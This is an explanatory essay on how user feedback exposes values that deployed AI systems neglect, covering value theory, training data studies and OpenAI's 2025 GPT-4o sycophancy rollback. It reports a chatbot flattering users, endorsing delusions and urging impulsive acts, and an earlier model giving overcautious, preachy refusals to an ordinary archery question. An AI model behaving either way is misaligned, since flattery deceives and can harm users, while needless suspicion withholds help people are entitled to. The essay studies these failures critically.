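# How user feedback reveals values that a deployed AI system has neglected, and how organisations act on it

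## What does it mean for a deployed AI system to overlook a value?

User feedback on an AI system consists of the ratings, complaints, reviews and passing remarks people produce while using it. Developers read it mostly to find errors and decide what to build next. It can also show that a system neglects something its users care about, such as honesty, independence or fair treatment, even though it passed every test its developers set. Most of the public evidence concerns consumer chatbots like ChatGPT, but the problem predates them and is easier to see in an ordinary parking app.

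Obie, Hussain and colleagues (2021) searched about 22,000 app reviews for complaints of this kind. Their paper, *A First Look at Human Values-Violation in App Reviews*, begins with an app that handles paid parking for city councils, universities and hospitals. Drivers pay only for the time they park, can see how much of it remains, and get a reminder before it runs out. One reviewer refused to give the app a location or access to photos. Another complained that skipping past an advert could sign a person up to a subscription, with no way to cancel it inside the app. A disabled driver who could not walk far to a ticket machine had hoped the app would help with a hospital visit, but it found no parking place there, and the driver called it "completely useless for me". Obie and colleagues call the app well-intentioned, which seems fair, and none of these complaints was about the accuracy of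 its timer.

### Values, and where they can go missing

A value is something that people consider important and use to judge whether a state of affairs is good. Privacy, honesty and independence are all values, and all three are at stake in the parking reviews. Software researchers most often borrow their theory of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz (2022) describes values as emotionally charged beliefs that people rank against one another and that apply across situations. Applying across situations matters most for interpreting feedback, because it distinguishes a value from an attitude to one particular thing. The driver who would not share photos with a parking app would presumably also object to a torch app that asked for them.

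Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, sorts values into ten categories according to the goal behind each:

- self-direction: independent thought and action
- stimulation: novelty and challenge
- hedonism: pleasure
- achievement: success by social standards
- power: status and control over people and resources
- security: safety and stability
- conformity: restraint of impulses that would upset others
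- tradition: respect for inherited customs
- benevolence: the welfare of people one is close to
- universalism: the welfare of all people and of nature

Researchers in 18 countries added locally important values to Schwartz's survey to see whether its ten categories had missed anything, and they found no eleventh. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) later divided the same range of values into 19 narrower ones, so there is nothing special about the number ten. The categories are most useful for sorting more specific values. Obie and colleagues, for example, put privacy and independence under self-direction, honesty under benevolence, and equality under universalism.

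The theory also predicts which values will conflict. For instance, self-direction conflicts with security and conformity, and achievement can conflict with benevolence. A system that fully serves one value will usually neglect another, so a complaint that some value lost out does not by itself show that anybody made a mistake. The definition also does not imply that every value deserves weight, because people can cherish things that they have no good reason to cherish. When a value turns up in feedback, the developer learns something about users but still has to decide whether it ought to act on that value.

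Philosophers of technology distinguish between a system's intended, embodied and realised values. *Intended* values are the ones its designers were aiming at. A system *embodies* a value if its designers built it to serve that value and, as a result, proper use of it does so. *Realised* values are the ones that people's actual use of the system brings about. A smoke alarm with a badly designed sensor was intended to provide safety but does not embody it. A good smoke alarm embodies safety, but does not realise it if the owner has taken out the battery.

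User feedback is evidence about realised values, since reviewers can report what happened but seldom know what the designers intended. The remedy depends on why the value was not realised. If the design is sound but people are using it badly, better instructions may be enough. If the designers aimed at the value and missed, they need to redesign. If they never aimed at it, they have to add it to their aims before redesigning. Designers may not have foreseen a harm, but if they keep reading about it in reviews, they eventually have a duty to design against it.

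An *overlooked value* is one that matters to people affected by a system, but that its developers did not state, did not measure or let other goals outweigh when they built and tested it. Strictly speaking, the developers do the overlooking. When we say that a system overlooks a value, we mean that it behaves as one would expect if its developers had overlooked that value.

### How a chatbot gets its behaviour

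A parking app does what its programmers wrote. A chatbot's behaviour comes out of training, which gives a value more places to get lost.

Training starts from a base model, a network that has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers first train it further on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers combine several reward signals. In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the scores are based on questions such as whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and liked by users.

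The weight given to each score matters as much as which values are on the list. For example, a user might ask for an opinion on a weak business plan. In this invented case, a blunt answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.8. If only accuracy counts, the blunt answer wins easily. If accuracy has a weight of 0.4 and approval 0.6, the blunt answer totals 0.60 and the flattering one 0.68. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, even though accuracy is still on the list and nobody decided that approval should override it.

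Before a release, OpenAI runs the new model through offline evaluations (fixed sets of test prompts), has experienced staff talk to it, and checks it for safety. It then runs an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. OpenAI also changes models after release. It made five major updates to GPT‑4o, then a main ChatGPT model, in about a year. Frequent updates have continued. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the release of GPT‑5.3 Instant on March 3, 2026, and a further change on March 16 to stop it ending answers with teasers. Since updates can involve fresh training, a new version can serve a value less well than the previous one did.

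Developers also write *behaviour specifications*, which state how their models should behave. The best-known example, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), starts with the aims of empowering developers and users, preventing serious harm, and protecting the company's licence to operate. Under these aims, it sets hard rules that no user can override and defaults that users can change. For example, the model can roast a user who asks for it, despite a default against abuse. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a similar document in January 2026, which it calls a constitution and uses at several stages of training.

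Both documents describe intended behaviour, which the deployed models may not match. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the text is zero to three months ahead of the models' current behaviour, and acknowledges that training can teach a model things that contradict the text. For anyone reading complaints, a specification is useful mainly because it records the intended values. A reader can compare a complaint with the text and ask whether the behaviour is, in OpenAI's phrase, "a bug or a feature".

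### Unstated, unmeasured, outweighed

The definition of an overlooked value covers three ways developers can overlook one. These categories are provisional, not an established taxonomy, and real cases often fit more than one.

A value is *unstated* when nobody has written it down as something the system should respect. The Model Spec had no section on a user's relationships with other people until October 2025, when OpenAI added "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could feed isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) presents the change as making "longstanding goals more explicit", so people at the company may have held the value well before it was written down. In the same announcement, though, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models, and the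 following month it included emotional reliance in the pre-release review of GPT‑5.1. Unstated values tend to go unmeasured as well, because it is hard to build a test for something that nobody has named.

A value can also be in the specification but *unmeasured*, in which case reading the specification alone won't reveal that it was overlooked. The standard example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged it, but none of the evaluations OpenAI ran before releasing its April 2025 GPT‑4o update tracked it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

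Finally, developers can state a value, measure it, and still let it be *outweighed*. At the time of that update, OpenAI was already testing its models for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but it used the results mainly to track progress over time, not to block launches. Results that can block a launch will tend to outweigh those that can't. OpenAI did not report any specific launch that went ahead despite a bad honesty result, so this is evidence that honesty had a weak position in the launch process, not that it was overridden in a known case. The company has since committed to treating both hallucination and deception as possible grounds for holding a model back.

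### What does not count

Plenty of angry feedback has nothing to do with overlooked values, and some of the confusion is easy to avoid.

A *software fault* is a failure to do what the developers intended, and they can fix it without changing their minds about what is good. If the parking app listed no spaces at the hospital because of a corrupted database entry, that is a fault, however badly it affected the disabled driver. If the listing was complete but the designers had pictured only customers who can walk, they overlooked the value of independence. A useful test is to ask whether the complaint would still apply if the system worked exactly as its designers planned.

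Bugs and overlooked values are harder to separate than the test suggests. Obie and colleagues list bugs among the causes of value violations, alongside misunderstood requirements and profit-seeking design decisions, and note that bugs can stay unfixed for a long time when nothing raises their priority. Leaving a known fault unrepaired is good evidence of an organisation's priorities. In a trained model, the same behaviour can be both a bug and an overlooked value. GPT‑4o's flattery was a bug because it violated the Model Spec, and an overlooked value because the tests did not check for it.

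An *individual preference* concerns only one particular thing. One reviewer of a planning app wanted to give each event its own colour, because the reviewer liked to group meetings that way. The sensible response is a setting, much as ChatGPT lets people adjust how warm or enthusiastic it sounds. A complaint points to a value when the reason behind it applies to other features and products, and when other people can recognise it as a reason even if they would rank it lower. The number of people who share a concern is a poor guide to whether it reflects a value. A million people may share a taste in colours, while only a handful of the parking app's users may be unable to walk to a ticket machine.

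An overlooked value is hardest to distinguish from one lost in a *deliberate trade-off*, in which the people responsible considered the value, understood what they were giving up, and chose something else for reasons they can state. The Model Spec includes the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI's preferred answer supplies the plan, and an answer that first asks the user to justify the venture ethically counts as a violation. Someone who thinks public health should come first may object strongly, and may be right, but OpenAI did not overlook the issue. It wrote down its choice and gave intellectual freedom as a reason. When a value is outweighed in the sense that matters here, nobody made such a decision. The loss resulted from the weights, or from a launch process in which nobody had to defend it.

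Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company failed to consider a value or knowingly set it aside. The parking company may never have thought about how its subscription screen looked to a driver in a hurry, or it may have thought about it carefully and kept the screen for the revenue. In the second case, "overlooked" understates the company's responsibility, because users are complaining about a deliberate decision.

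### A hard case: the disrespectful refusal

Suppose a user says that a chatbot's refusal was disrespectful. The developers may have neglected the value of respect, or the user may be irritated at not getting something the chatbot was right to withhold.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for help with trajectory calculations for a very long-distance archery shot. The older model, GPT‑5.2 Instant, agrees to help, but first says it cannot assist with accurately hitting a real target, offers to work with fictional numbers, and asks whether this is for a story or for real archery. The newer model asks for the draw weight and the arrow's mass and starts on the physics. Users had told OpenAI that the older model could be overly cautious or preachy, and the company accepted that the model's tone sometimes made "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions".

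The archer's complaint meets the test for a value because the wish to be treated as a competent adult with an ordinary purpose applies well beyond archery. In Schwartz's scheme, this wish is closest to self-direction. It appears in the Model Spec under "Assume best intentions", but OpenAI probably didn't measure it, since the company says that problems of tone and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks". So the value seems to have been overlooked in the same way as with sycophancy, except that the model was too suspicious instead of too flattering.

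If the user instead asks for instructions for making a bomb, they may feel just as insulted by a refusal and use exactly the same words. But here the refusal follows a hard rule that OpenAI adopted knowingly, so the user's anger doesn't reveal anything the company had failed to consider. A developer can be right to withhold the instructions and still have a model that lectures people, a style that nobody may have chosen. Somebody has to read the conversation to distinguish these cases, because a thumbs-down alone is not enough.

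Correcting the neglect of one value can also put another at risk. GPT‑5.3 Instant refuses less often, and its pre-release tests showed regressions on sexual content and self-harm, as VentureBeat reported. OpenAI still released it. For sexual content, the company relied on separate safeguards in ChatGPT. For self-harm, it cited trials with real users, in which it had seen no increase in undesirable responses, and promised to keep monitoring. The timing does not prove that looser refusals caused the lower scores. But OpenAI knew about the regressions and explained its decision, so the release was a trade-off that people can dispute rather than a case of overlooking a value.

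## Why do values go unnoticed before release?

OpenAI could weigh the regressions in GPT‑5.3 Instant because its tests had found them. For several reasons, though, such problems often go unnoticed until people start using the system. The training examples may contain little about a value. The tests may cover only what their designers expected users to care about. The people who rate a model's answers are in a different position from the people who will use it. And some values become relevant to a technology only after it has spread. Researchers have measured the effects of training data and testing fairly directly. The evidence for the other two reasons consists more of argument and examples.

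### Rare values in the training data

Developers often train chatbots using *preference data*, which consists of prompts, two possible answers to each, and a record of which answer a rater chose. They train a separate reward model to predict the raters' choices, then use its scores as a reward signal when training the chatbot. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If hardly any of the examples involve justice, one might expect the finished model to handle justice badly.

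*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) counted how often different values appear in three public datasets. The largest, from Anthropic, has about 169,000 pairs of answers. OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons has 19,578 entries, and Alpaca GPT-4-LLM has 52,002 instructions with answers. The team drew up seven categories of value from 120 journal articles, mostly in philosophy. Five researchers then labelled 6,501 examples from the Anthropic data by hand, giving each the value that seemed dominant. When all five labelled the same 200 examples, they agreed closely (0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

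| Value | Example of a user's message | Share of the 6,501 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | Where can I get a flu vaccination? | 36.96% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | Which military branch is the largest? | 30.75% |
| Duty and accountability | A plan to rob a dentist | 9.52% |
| Civility and tolerance | A request for insults about an ethnic group | 7.61% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | A wish to feel less anxious around people | 6.09% |
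| Well-being and peace | How can I lose ten pounds fast? | 5.94% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | How do I buy a slave? | 3.12% |

The researchers trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on all three datasets. Wisdom and knowledge ranked first in all three, with 78.17% of WebGPT, 66.56% of Alpaca and about 34% of the Anthropic data. Justice and rights ranked last, with 0.04% (about eight examples), 0.17% and 1.76% respectively. The classifier was right in 84% of the cases that people checked, so a count as small as eight is unreliable, but the overall ranking is probably sound.

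Models trained on this data don't necessarily neglect justice. The table suggests that the labels mostly reflect the topic of the conversation. For example, an accurate answer about flu vaccinations counts as information seeking, even though it may teach a model something about honesty. A model also may not need many examples to learn that it shouldn't help people buy slaves.

The labels also don't show which way the data pushes a model. In the Anthropic data, justice and rights account for 1.76% of the answers raters chose and 1.76% of those they rejected. Preference training works from the difference between the two, so its effect depends on what the chosen answers said. Obi and colleagues found some bad ones. In one example, which counts towards civility and tolerance, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the rater chose an answer that goes along with the idea.

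The researchers accept that an imbalance does not necessarily make a model perform poorly. Their main worry is that a handful of examples cannot cover the many forms a question about justice can take. They did not train models on the data to test this, but three other groups have run relevant experiments.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked the positions that models took on topics such as immigration and abortion at successive points in training. Most of the change came while the models were learning from example answers, before they had seen any preference data. After training on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the probability that a small Llama model would take a neutral position on immigration rose by 0.38. After training on Alpaca, a different collection, that probability rose by only 0.01, while the probability of a supportive position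 rose by 0.15. Preference training usually changed less, because the chosen and rejected answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values. There were exceptions, such as one training method that raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.27. Still, organisations that audit only preference data may be examining the less important stage.

Imbalance does more damage when the examples disagree with one another. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly answered differently. They trained models on mixtures of those answers, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. On questions that the training covered, the models exaggerated the imbalance. If a group supplied 30% of the training answers, the model gave that group's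 answer less than 30% of the time. The effect was smaller when the models reasoned before answering. The experiment gives more reason to worry about the minority side of a dispute than about the rare subjects counted in *Value Imprint*.

The same data can also produce different values in different models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, 2026) compared ten publicly available reward models. Those built on Llama favoured language about agency (roughly, achievement and control), while those built on Gemma favoured language about communion, or connection with others. The difference persisted even when the preference data and training procedure were identical. So a developer could balance its preference data perfectly and still get a reward model that favours some values over others.

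Outsiders can't count how often each value appears in the preference data behind commercial chatbots, because companies keep most of that data private. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this also prevents outsiders from checking whether a model behaves as its raters' instructions intended. Where the data is available, the rarity of a value is a good reason to test the model for it, but weak evidence that the model neglects it.

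### Tests that cover what their designers expected

The best-known gap in a developer's tests is OpenAI's lack of a test for sycophancy, but researchers are often vague about values too. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) found that 79% of the alignment papers it reviewed neither defined nor described "values".

In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) show how much a reasonable set of tests can miss. They built MyScholarQA, a tool that writes research reports tailored to each user. The tool infers a profile of the user's knowledge, style and opinions from papers the user picks. When the user asks a question, it proposes actions, such as adding a section on metrics, and then writes a report based on the ones the user approves.

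The researchers first evaluated the tool without any users, as is normal in their field. They created simulated users by pairing research questions with sets of papers by real computer scientists, and they used an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output) to score the results. The tool beat five other systems on three of five measures of report quality, and about 97% of the statements in its profiles were consistent with the papers they cited.

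Then they interviewed 21 computer science researchers for 90 minutes each. The participants brought their own papers and questions and talked through their reactions as they used the tool. They were satisfied with 73% of its output. One of the researchers went through all 1,044 judgments to see what was wrong with the rest, and identified nine common errors:

- *Profiles* used the wrong technical terms for the person's field, applied something true of a few papers to all of the person's work, presented ordinary conventions of the field as personal traits, or drew false contrasts of the form "you are X, not Y".
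- *Proposed actions* were too narrow, or strayed from the question.
- *Reports* were too vague, came in a format the user did not want, or ignored part of an action that the user had approved.

The earlier tests detected none of these. Some have little to do with values, such as a person's preference for bullet points in this tool. But a profile that overstates someone's expertise misrepresents them, and a report that ignores an approved action takes away some of the user's control. Some participants also rejected actions because they doubted that the tool could carry them out, which is hard to discover without asking users.

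The researchers found a worse example while checking profiles of simulated users. One profile included a statement that a person might not be a native English speaker, based on awkward phrasing in their papers. That statement could be consistent with the papers, properly cited and quite specific, and so score well on the tests, none of which covered whether it was insulting.

Balepur and colleagues also checked whether LLM judges could have caught the nine errors if someone had thought to look for them. They gave four judges the material the users had seen, a definition of each error and six worked examples, and asked them to predict whether the user was satisfied. For every output that a user disliked, the test included two that the same user liked, so always answering "satisfied" would be right two times out of three. None of the judges did significantly better than that. Changing the number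 of examples, or dropping the definitions, made little difference.

This is a fairly small study of one tool, with participants from one profession. The tool and the offline judge ran on models from 2025, and a newer judge, or one trained on real users' ratings, might do better. Predicting one person's reaction is also harder than recognising a fault that would bother almost everybody, so LLM judges could still be useful for finding overlooked values. But the result does show that high scores on a developer's own measures are poor evidence about anything those measures leave out. Yet studies with real users are rare. Of 31 papers on personalisation at a major language-technology conference in 2025, only two included one.

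### Raters are not in the users' position

Before release, developers consult human raters, who produce much of the preference data. *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, 2024) argues that this cannot be enough, because values are *situated*. In this view, a value such as fairness has no complete meaning until someone applies it in a particular situation, which includes the person, the AI system and the surrounding circumstances.

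They describe three ways in which values vary between situations. People *interpret* the same value differently. Some will regard a statement blaming immigrants for every problem as hate speech, others as a frustrated political opinion. The *means* of serving a value also vary. To protect the worst-off, a lender should be especially careful not to approve loans that people can't repay, whereas a hospital should be especially careful not to miss a diagnosis. Finally, people *rank* values differently, for instance when they decide how much hateful speech to tolerate for the sake of free expression.

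Some evidence for the point about interpretation comes from *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho, 2026), which analysed PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots and opinions about them from people in many countries. Truthfulness looked like a value everyone shared, but people defined it in different and sometimes conflicting ways. A developer could therefore state truthfulness as a value, test for it, and still neglect what some users mean by the word.

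If values depend on the situation, it matters who the raters are. Arzberger and colleagues cite figures from 2022 in which about half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi and about half were aged 25 to 34, while 68% of Anthropic's were white. A more representative group would help, but its members would still be rating answers at work rather than using the system for their own purposes. Raters also typically record which answer they prefer, but not why, or what was going on in their lives at the time.

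Arzberger and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case. A rater asks a model for advice about stress and gets two answers, one with practical steps and one with sympathy. The rater is very stressed that day and picks the sympathetic answer. Training then treats the choice as a general preference for sympathy, and the model becomes less useful to people who need practical help.

The example is not convincing as it stands, because thousands of ratings would average out one rater's bad day. The argument works only if raters' circumstances differ consistently from users'. They probably do, because raters do not bear the consequences of the answers. A rater who prefers flattering comments on a weak business plan will not lose money on the business.

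In the studies Arzberger and colleagues cite, raters agreed with one another only 63% to 77% of the time. A single reward model averages their judgements into one score, which tends to favour the majority.

Some ratings may not express a value. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite decades of research in which people answered survey questions without having a real opinion, or made one up on the spot. In the rating data they examined, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The raters' inconsistency was also biased in particular directions, so collecting more ratings of the same kind would not cancel it out.

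Arzberger and colleagues expect people of similar age or culture to have much in common, so developers need not treat every user as a special case. But Arzberger and colleagues also argue that developers cannot anticipate everything, and that some of the information has to come from users while they are using the system.

### Values that change through use

Even a developer that consulted the right people could miss a value that became relevant only later. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* found that 53% of the alignment papers it reviewed treated values as static, so they did not allow for this.

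van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, give an account of how technology changes values. Building on the work of the philosopher John Dewey, they treat values as tools for judging situations, which people carry over from earlier experience and share to some extent with others. A tool that worked well in the past may not suit a situation that a new technology creates.

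The process starts with what they call an *indeterminate situation*. People feel uneasy about something, but can't yet say what the problem is. Their unease leads to an *inquiry*, in which they try to name the problem, see whether their existing values help, act on a possible answer and find out whether it works. If it doesn't, they try again. Inquiry may be private, but the authors are mainly interested in cases where many people go through it together. It can end in one of three ways:

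- *Value dynamism*: people reinterpret an existing value for the case at hand. Google designed its Glass headset, introduced in 2013, to give wearers control over their own data. The people around them could not tell whether the camera was recording, and came up with new ideas of privacy that covered bystanders.
- *Value adaptation*: the new interpretation spreads to other cases and changes the general value. After years of trouble over old photos and convictions that stayed online, Europe recognised a "right to be forgotten" in 2014.
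- *Value emergence*: no existing value resolves the situation, so people develop a new one and begin applying it elsewhere. Sustainability became a widely shared value in the twentieth century, though people had worried about exhausting the land since ancient times.

The boundaries between the three are loose. Van de Poel and Kudina acknowledge that the right to be forgotten could count as any of them, because since 1974 British law had already allowed people not to disclose some old convictions.

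Ride-hailing apps are one example of this process. According to TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* (2023), designers of apps like Uber needed to consider values such as privacy and transparency. Once the apps were in use, it emerged that they were contributing to violence against women, including sexual assault, rape and murder. Companies took some time to respond with better driver screening, a way to share ride details with trusted contacts, and an emergency button.

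In van de Poel and Kudina's terms, the reports of violence created the unsettling situation, the inquiry identified women's safety as the value at stake, and the new features were an attempt to resolve the situation. This was closer to value dynamism, as companies worked out what passenger safety requires when an app puts a woman alone in a stranger's car. It was not value emergence, because women's safety was not a new value. If designers of other services have since learned to think about safety in the same way, that would count as value adaptation.

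The value itself may not have changed. Getting into a stranger's car was a familiar danger long before these apps existed, and many women could have told the designers so. On that view, the companies overlooked a value, and talk of "value change" makes the oversight sound unavoidable. Whether a value changed or was overlooked matters for judging responsibility, but it is often hard to tell. OpenAI's late addition of emotional reliance to its tests raises the same question, because it was hard to know how much people would rely on chatbots before millions were using them.

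TU Delft recommends looking for such effects in pilot tests before a large launch. That will work for common problems, like bystanders' discomfort with Glass. It is less likely to work for rare, severe ones, because a pilot covering a few thousand rides might not include an assault.

### Were the values ever in the product?

Johnson and Verdicchio (2024), in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, reject the assumption behind everything so far, that a system has values which careful developers could have found before release. They argue that values belong to people, that code is only instructions to a computer, and that people attribute values to a system because of what happens when it operates among users, companies and institutions. On this view, known as *co-production*, technology and society shape each other, so a value is never something fixed that a designer inserts into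 a product.

A good example is an automated system for distributing adverts on a social network. Researchers used it to place an advert for jobs in science and engineering, which they had written to be gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it. The system auctioned each user's attention, and showing the job advert to young women cost more because advertisers of other products would pay more to reach them. The bias came from the auction rules combined with what other advertisers were willing to pay, so an engineer could have searched the code for a rule about gender without finding one.

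A second example is Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system. Suppose it protects people until Hamas changes its tactics and some missiles get through. The software hasn't changed, but the outcome is the opposite of what its designers wanted. Johnson and Verdicchio ask what has happened to the value supposedly embedded in the system, and they criticise van de Poel's earlier work on embedded values.

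Van de Poel can reasonably answer that Iron Dome could still embody the value of safety while failing to realise it, just as a smoke alarm does when someone has removed its battery. The objection also doesn't count against the account of value change, which already treats values as open to reinterpretation. The job advert is harder to explain in this way, because everyone was using the system as intended and nothing had broken.

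Johnson and Verdicchio accept that a system's features give people reasons to attribute values to it, and that redesign can be part of a solution. But if they are right, testing a model on its own will miss any value that depends on how other people behave around it. Developers would have to test it together with the people and incentives that will surround it in use, and conditions could still change after release. Rewriting the code may not be enough to repair the system either. In the job advert case, someone might have to change how the auction sets prices. A woman who complains that the adverts are biased can be right even if the code contains nothing about gender.

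## What did the ChatGPT sycophancy episode of 2025 show?

The best-documented case of a developer overlooking a value and then hearing about it from users is the GPT‑4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. OpenAI first published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then, on May 2, a much longer one covering the training, the tests and the decision to launch. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) later described events inside the company, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some of them spoke anonymously, so a few of the details come only from three or four unnamed people.

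### The timeline

In its release notes for April 25, OpenAI described "subtle changes" that would make GPT‑4o more proactive and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes. Nobody reading this would have expected a flatterer. Events then moved quickly:

- *April 24–25 (Thursday and Friday)*: OpenAI rolled the update out to ChatGPT users.
- *The weekend*: staff monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback. By Sunday they could see that something was wrong.
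- *Late on Sunday, April 27*: OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery.
- *April 28*: it began restoring an earlier version of GPT‑4o. This took about 24 hours, because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.
- *April 29*: chief executive Sam Altman announced that free users had the old version back and that paying users would have it later that day, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

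Some of the flattery was silly, as when ChatGPT told a user who had mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. But users also reported that the model was endorsing delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI accepted that, besides flattering people, the model had been validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

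### How training probably caused it

The update combined several changes meant to improve GPT‑4o's use of feedback, its memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably encouraged sycophancy just as the primary one was losing influence.

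Each change had looked beneficial on its own. As an invented example, suppose that an honest answer originally outscores a flattering one by 0.10, and that each of three changes narrows the gap by 0.04. The honest answer still leads by 0.06 after one change and by 0.02 after two. After all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.02, and training starts to favour it. Testing the changes one at a time would not have revealed this. OpenAI also tested the combined model, but not for sycophancy.

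This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI presented it as an early assessment and hedged most of it. OpenAI did not disclose what the primary signal measured or how much weight each signal had. Neither of its accounts includes the most informative experiment, training the same update without the ratings signal to see how much of the flattery disappeared. The evidence on memory is weaker still, since OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

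Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler account, in which staff examined what had gone into the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But after the rollback, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, which would include the March version. If the new signal arrived only in April, something else must have contributed.

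It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was. In its first account, OpenAI said it generally used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in teaching its models, but in its second it described the data as an "additional" signal introduced with this update. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that OpenAI had collected the data for years but apparently hadn't used it in this way before. Perhaps OpenAI had used ratings less directly earlier, in which case they could have contributed to the March version too.

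### What each stage of review found

Engineers made many candidate versions of the update and A/B tested the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. One of these, which staff came to call HH, stood out.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. OpenAI later concluded that they had not been broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. It was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance and the mirroring of users, but had not yet made any of this work part of the launch process. It could have done so sooner, since Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

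The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested whether a malicious user could get the model to cause harm and how it answered high-stakes questions on subjects like suicide and health. Someone with a bad business plan isn't malicious or asking for anything forbidden, so a model could pass these tests and still encourage them to put their savings into the plan.

The expert testers, whose hands-on sessions OpenAI calls "vibe checks", came closest to finding the problem. Some reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. According to OpenAI, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, although people at the company had been discussing it as a risk in GPT‑4o for some time.

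Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning from the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If the people who approved the launch knew about that discussion, they were closer to making a deliberate trade-off than to overlooking a value. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report whether they had read it.

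Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the small number of users in the A/B test preferred the responses of the new model, HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The rate at which people returned had by then become an important measure of success at OpenAI.

The company therefore had to choose between good metrics and a few testers' misgivings. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

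The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because it partly relied on the same kind of feedback as the training. OpenAI had trained the model to earn a thumbs-up and then counted thumbs-up to help decide whether the model was good. If ratings favour agreeable answers, that bias would affect both the training and the test. OpenAI did not make this point, though it admitted that the A/B test lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy. The testers' impressions were vague, but they did not depend on users' ratings or on an existing test for the problem.

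Return visits are an ambiguous measure as well. People may come back because ChatGPT is useful, as OpenAI's spokesperson argued, or because it flatters them. In a study that began in 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This is a good reason not to treat frequent use as a sign that people are doing well, though it doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, since unhappy people may use chatbots more.

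### Why users noticed after the launch

Users complained about the flattery right away, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Feedback had helped cause the problem and justify the launch, and it then helped expose the mistake. OpenAI has not published how much the complaints contributed compared with its own monitoring, or whether thumbs-down ratings rose over the weekend.

It is also uncertain why people in the A/B test liked a model that so many others complained about. OpenAI blamed its focus on short-term feedback, which did not account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This makes sense, because people may enjoy a compliment at first but find it grating after many repetitions. After the launch, users could also compare hundreds of screenshots and see a pattern, whereas a single answer praising a café would have looked like one odd response.

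Most users may also have kept liking the update, with the complaints coming from a vocal minority. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a very small minority could produce many complaints. OpenAI would still have had a good reason to act, because the complaints were about behaviour that its Model Spec already discouraged.

Anyone sorting user feedback into praise and complaints would have counted some of the earliest evidence as praise. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who were having wonderful conversations with ChatGPT. The writers felt that no human being had ever understood them so well, and that the chatbot was helping them make sense of cosmic questions. Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress,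 because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation.

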